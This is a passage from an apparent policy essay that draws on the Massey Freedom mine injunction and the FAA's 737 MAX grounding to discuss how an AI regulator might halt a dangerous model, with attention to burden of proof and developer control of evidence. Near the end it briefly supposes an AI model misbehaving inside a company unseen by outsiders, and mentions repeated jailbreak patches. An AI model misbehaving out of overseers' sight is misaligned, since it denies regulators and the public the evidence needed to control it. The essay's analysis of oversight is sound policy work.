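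The government had plenty of evidence that Freedom broke the rules. MSHA had issued 1,952 citations and 81 orders in eight inspections over two years, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *MSHA asks for preliminary injunction against Freedom Energy Mining Co*. The mine released about 1.8 million cubic feet of explosive methane a day, and roof falls had injured seven miners in two years.

Massey could reply that the feared disaster had not happened. NPR found that no miner had died at Freedom since at least 1995, and that its reported injury rate in 2009 was close to half the national rate. The Labor Department's chief lawyer answered that Massey had admitted under-reporting injuries by more than 30%. Freedom's true rate may therefore have been somewhat higher, but it was probably still below average. A law that required deaths first would not have covered the mine. The government was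 instead using broken rules and near misses to argue that a catastrophe lay ahead, and an AI agency would probably have to do the same.

Massey stopped producing coal there just before Thanksgiving, about three weeks after the filing, according to NPR's *Landmark Mine Safety Case Survives First Court Test* (2010). It then announced it would close the mine for good. Tony Oppegard, a lawyer for miners, said he didn't think Massey would have done so without the suit. Massey blamed the mine's age and size, and had said on the day of the filing that it might idle the mine. The suit therefore probably hastened a decision the company was already considering.

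The case continued because about 60 workers would spend several months underground removing equipment. Massey argued that the government had to try milder measures first. Judge Amul Thapar rejected that argument on 22 December, ruling that the Secretary could come to court "without trudging through a series of administrative procedures", as NPR's *Judge Upholds Effort To Seek Injunction Against Massey Mine* (2010) reported. The AEGIS draft does nearly the opposite, requiring Commerce to explain why no alternative to a halt would work. The Secretary could start the case on her belief alone, but to win an injunction she would have had to prove that the violations were serious enough.

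She never had to, because the two sides settled on 5 January 2011, the day a three-day hearing was due to begin. The judge signed an order that let MSHA withdraw miners immediately for a broad range of hazards and violations, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Department, Massey Energy reach settlement agreement* (2011). A senior manager had to be at the mine on every shift and countersign the safety examinations. Massey had to pay idled miners for up to a week and then offer them equivalent work within 60 miles. If Massey disobeyed the order, the judge could hold it in contempt.

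The settlement came 63 days after the filing, about as long as Florida had waited by early December for a ruling on its request against OpenAI. A court can be quicker when the facts are simpler. In *USA v. Manalapan Mining Company, Inc. et al* (2010), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, the Labor Department accused another operator on 19 April 2010 of giving advance notice of inspections, and the judge ruled on its request for a preliminary injunction 38 days later. The Labor Department could also have asked for a temporary restraining order against Freedom, which the Mine Act allows for up to seven days without notice to the company.

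The agency caused a longer delay than the court did. In June an MSHA official wrote in an internal e-mail that Freedom should be the "test case", but the department took almost five months to file. Six rock falls occurred in that time, according to NPR's *Massey To Close Ky. Mine That Regulators Wanted Seized* (2010), and one would have killed two miners if a power cut hadn't kept them away.

The Labor Department's chief lawyer said the settlement imposed requirements that the government could not have obtained through its own administrative process. Such a court order suits a company that fixes each problem and then lets it return, because the judge can keep supervising the company. An AI developer that patched one jailbreak after another might need a similar order. But the order applied only to Freedom, and the department had not filed a second suit when the case settled, according to NPR's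 *Landmark Coal Mine Safety Enforcement Case Settled* (2011).

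## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an airliner at once, without asking a judge or first proving what is wrong with it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the agency projected about 15 more fatal crashes if Boeing never fixed the fault, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the agency took three days to ground the fleet. Like the mine-safety agency before Upper Big Branch, the FAA held back from using a strong power, because its officials wanted better evidence than the law required.

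### The power to ground an aircraft

Section 46105(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the head of the FAA issue an order that takes effect immediately after determining that there is an emergency related to safety in air commerce. The law doesn't define an emergency, set a standard of proof or require a hearing first. It also sets no minimum level of harm, unlike the FRONTIER Act, which sets a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

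Anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The court can pause the order for good cause, but it must accept the FAA's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. Substantial evidence is evidence a reasonable person could accept, even if the judges would have weighed it differently.

The FAA eventually grounded the 737 MAX without having to find that the plane was defective or that another crash was likely. In the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting administrator cited "some similarities" between the two crashes, which justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The order had no expiry date, and an airline that defied it could lose its permission to operate. Planes already in the air could finish their flights, and airlines could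 get permits to move empty planes for storage or repair.

### The first crash and the December risk analysis

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

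Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to deal with such a malfunction. It had already decided that MCAS would have to be redesigned as the permanent solution. On 3 December its engineers projected that, even with the directive in force, a fleet growing to 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years unless Boeing fixed the software. An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the planes keep flying in the meantime.

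The projection assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. A rough calculation, made with hindsight, shows how much depended on that assumption. If the 15 projected crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 planes and 30 years, the 387 planes in service by March had about a 2% chance of a crash in the seven months before the fix. Boeing eventually lost about $1 billion for each month of the grounding, so stopping the planes until July might have cost $7 billion. Another crash might have cost $22 billion. About $2 billion of that is for 190 deaths, at the roughly $10 million per life that American transport officials use, and $20 billion is for the long grounding that would follow.

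By the C/H rule, grounding the planes was worthwhile only if the chance of a crash was above about 32%. A 2% chance is well below that, so the rule would favor letting them fly. But the chance rises with the share of crews who fail to react properly, and it passes 32% when that share reaches about one in six.

There was reason to suspect that the share was that high. By December, two crews were known to have faced the malfunction. The first recovered with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The second, flying the same plane a day later, crashed. Two cases are a tiny sample, and a biased one, because it took a crash to reveal the fault. The FAA could also argue that its directive had prepared later crews. Still, one failure in two is hard to reconcile with an expected rate of one in 100.

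In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". He later told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the December analysis.

### Three days in March

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators had much the same early information but reacted differently.

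| Date and Washington time | Action | What the regulator had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounded its planes | Both planes were nearly new and crashed soon after takeoff |
| 11 March | The FAA told foreign regulators that the planes could keep flying | Outside reports of similarities, but no data it thought could support a conclusion |
| 12 March, 3 p.m. | The EU's suspension took effect | A second crash, with the cause still unknown |
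| 12 March, 6:10 p.m. | The FAA said it had no basis for a grounding | No "systemic performance issues" in the records it had reviewed |
| 13 March, 3 p.m. | The FAA grounded the planes | Better satellite data and a part from the wreckage |

EASA, the European regulator, suspended flights because it could not rule out that the two crashes had a similar cause, without claiming to know why the second plane had crashed (*Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019). The FAA wanted positive evidence of a link. It received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but the data were not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air flight, according to Airliner Watch (2023). Shepardson reported that FAA officials were frustrated that foreign regulators had grounded the planes before having data connecting the crashes.

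Some FAA engineers in Seattle disagreed with the decision to wait and recommended grounding the plane during the investigation because the crashes looked similar to them. In a preliminary estimate, one engineer put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed. An FAA official said this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to NBC San Diego.

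On the morning of 13 March, Boeing asked for an urgent call with Bahrami. Its staff overlaid the two flight paths on a screen to show how closely they matched. They also reported that investigators had found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he then walked to the acting administrator's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet".

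This evidence was better than what the FAA had the day before, but it wasn't proof. Pilots normally retract the flaps soon after takeoff, and the agency still had no data from the Ethiopian plane's flight recorder. The officials had been waiting for a plausible physical link between the crashes, which is much less than a proven cause but more than the law required.

### Whether the FAA was right to wait

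The FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response. A good argument for this approach is that planes crash because of bad weather, poor maintenance and pilot error as well as bad design, so a regulator that grounds a model whenever the public is alarmed will often ground a safe one. The growing list of foreign groundings did not prove much either. If dozens of regulators act on the same news reports, they provide little more evidence than one.

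A mistaken grounding could also have been very expensive. The actual one lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Airlines and passengers bore costs too. A grounding is also hard to end quickly, because the regulator has to explain why a plane it called unsafe days earlier is now safe.

But in March the choice was whether to ground the planes for a few days while investigators compared the flights. At the same rate of loss, a three-day grounding would have cost about $100 million. The preliminary estimate implies a daily risk of about 0.5%, coincidentally the same as for the invented AI model in the worked example. The risk over three days was therefore about 1.4%, and the expected cost of waiting was about $300 million. The estimate was a draft, and a lower one could reverse the result. Foreign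 groundings had also removed much of the danger by the second evening. The three-day delay was therefore probably a smaller mistake than letting the planes fly for 89 days after the December review.

At a hearing in December 2019, FAA administrator Stephen Dickson defended the decision to keep the planes flying after the first crash by saying the agency had not known the crash's root cause. He later wrote to the committee's chair that the FAA had known a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. Indonesia's final report on the crash took a year, so an agency that always waited for a root cause could hardly ever use an emergency power.

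In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after battery fires that killed nobody, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). It didn't wait for investigators, who finished their report on one of the fires in November 2014. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) reports that the agency grounded 171 planes in January 2024, the day after a panel called a door plug failed on one of them. Both dangers were easier to see than a software fault, and criticism of the 2019 delay may have made officials quicker in 2024. Still, the cases show that the timing of a grounding depends heavily on what evidence officials choose to wait for.

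The Transportation Department's Inspector General examined that choice in a 2023 report. According to HSToday, the Inspector General found that the FAA had followed its own risk-assessment process after the crashes, but that the process left much to engineers' judgment and the agency had not updated the underlying order in over a decade. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and the FAA agreed. Officials might still hesitate to act, but a written procedure would make them state what evidence they are waiting for and let others question whether they need it.

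### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

The share of pilots who would react in time was the weakest estimate in the December analysis, and Boeing had evidence about it from a 2012 simulator test. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but told the committee it could find no record of having shared it with the FAA.

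If the FAA had known about the test, it would have had a strong reason to ask for more tests before assuming that 99 pilots in 100 would cope, even though one pilot's slow response doesn't establish a failure rate.

The FAA relied on Boeing for test results and also let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the government's behalf. Citing an earlier Inspector General's review, Insurance Journal (2021) reported that FAA officials didn't receive details of changes to the plane and lacked the expertise and staff to oversee those employees properly. The agency's engineers didn't fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

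Even when Boeing did share information, the FAA checked whether the company had broken a rule when it should have asked whether the plane was dangerous. In December 2018, Boeing showed officials a list of things it had not fully analyzed, including what would happen if a single sensor sent MCAS false data. Boeing concluded that none of these gaps broke a rule, and the FAA's draft review in February 2019 also found no violation. Mine inspectors can often treat broken rules as evidence of danger, but that method fails when a dangerous product complies with the rules, as an AI model could under California's SB 53.

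The House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight partly on its closeness to Boeing. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's account of the March decision to ground the plane describes no similar request, and Boeing says it recommended the grounding on 13 March, according to Business Jet Traveler. So there is no good evidence that Boeing blocked the order. But the FAA acted only after Boeing had explained the new data, which gave the company a large influence over when officials felt they had enough evidence.

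### What control of the evidence does to a standard of proof

If an agency bears the burden of proof, missing evidence helps the company. The FAA had no measurements of how quickly ordinary pilots react to an MCAS failure, so it made an optimistic assumption. Boeing therefore did not need to argue for a higher standard of proof. Lowering the standard would have helped only a little, because officials who believed the 2% figure would still not have seen an emergency.

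Putting the burden of proof on the company helps, but the company can still interfere with the evidence. After the grounding, the planes couldn't return until Boeing had satisfied the FAA that its changes worked. The agency also checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the job to Boeing's employees. It rescinded the order on 18 November 2020. Yet the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, a question the FAA had already misjudged in 2018.

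An AI regulator would probably depend on the developer for information even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. A plane crash is public, satellites can track the flight, and investigators can recover the flight recorders. When an AI model misbehaves inside a company, the developer controls the logs, and outsiders may not know that anything happened. Independent evaluators could reduce this dependence if they ran their own tests instead of reviewing the developer's.

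A law could also let an agency assume the worst plausible answer on any point where the developer has evidence and doesn't produce it. Under such a law, the FAA would have assumed in December 2018 that many pilots would react too slowly, unless Boeing produced tests showing otherwise. Boeing would have had difficulty doing that, because the test it already had suggested that pilots could react too slowly.
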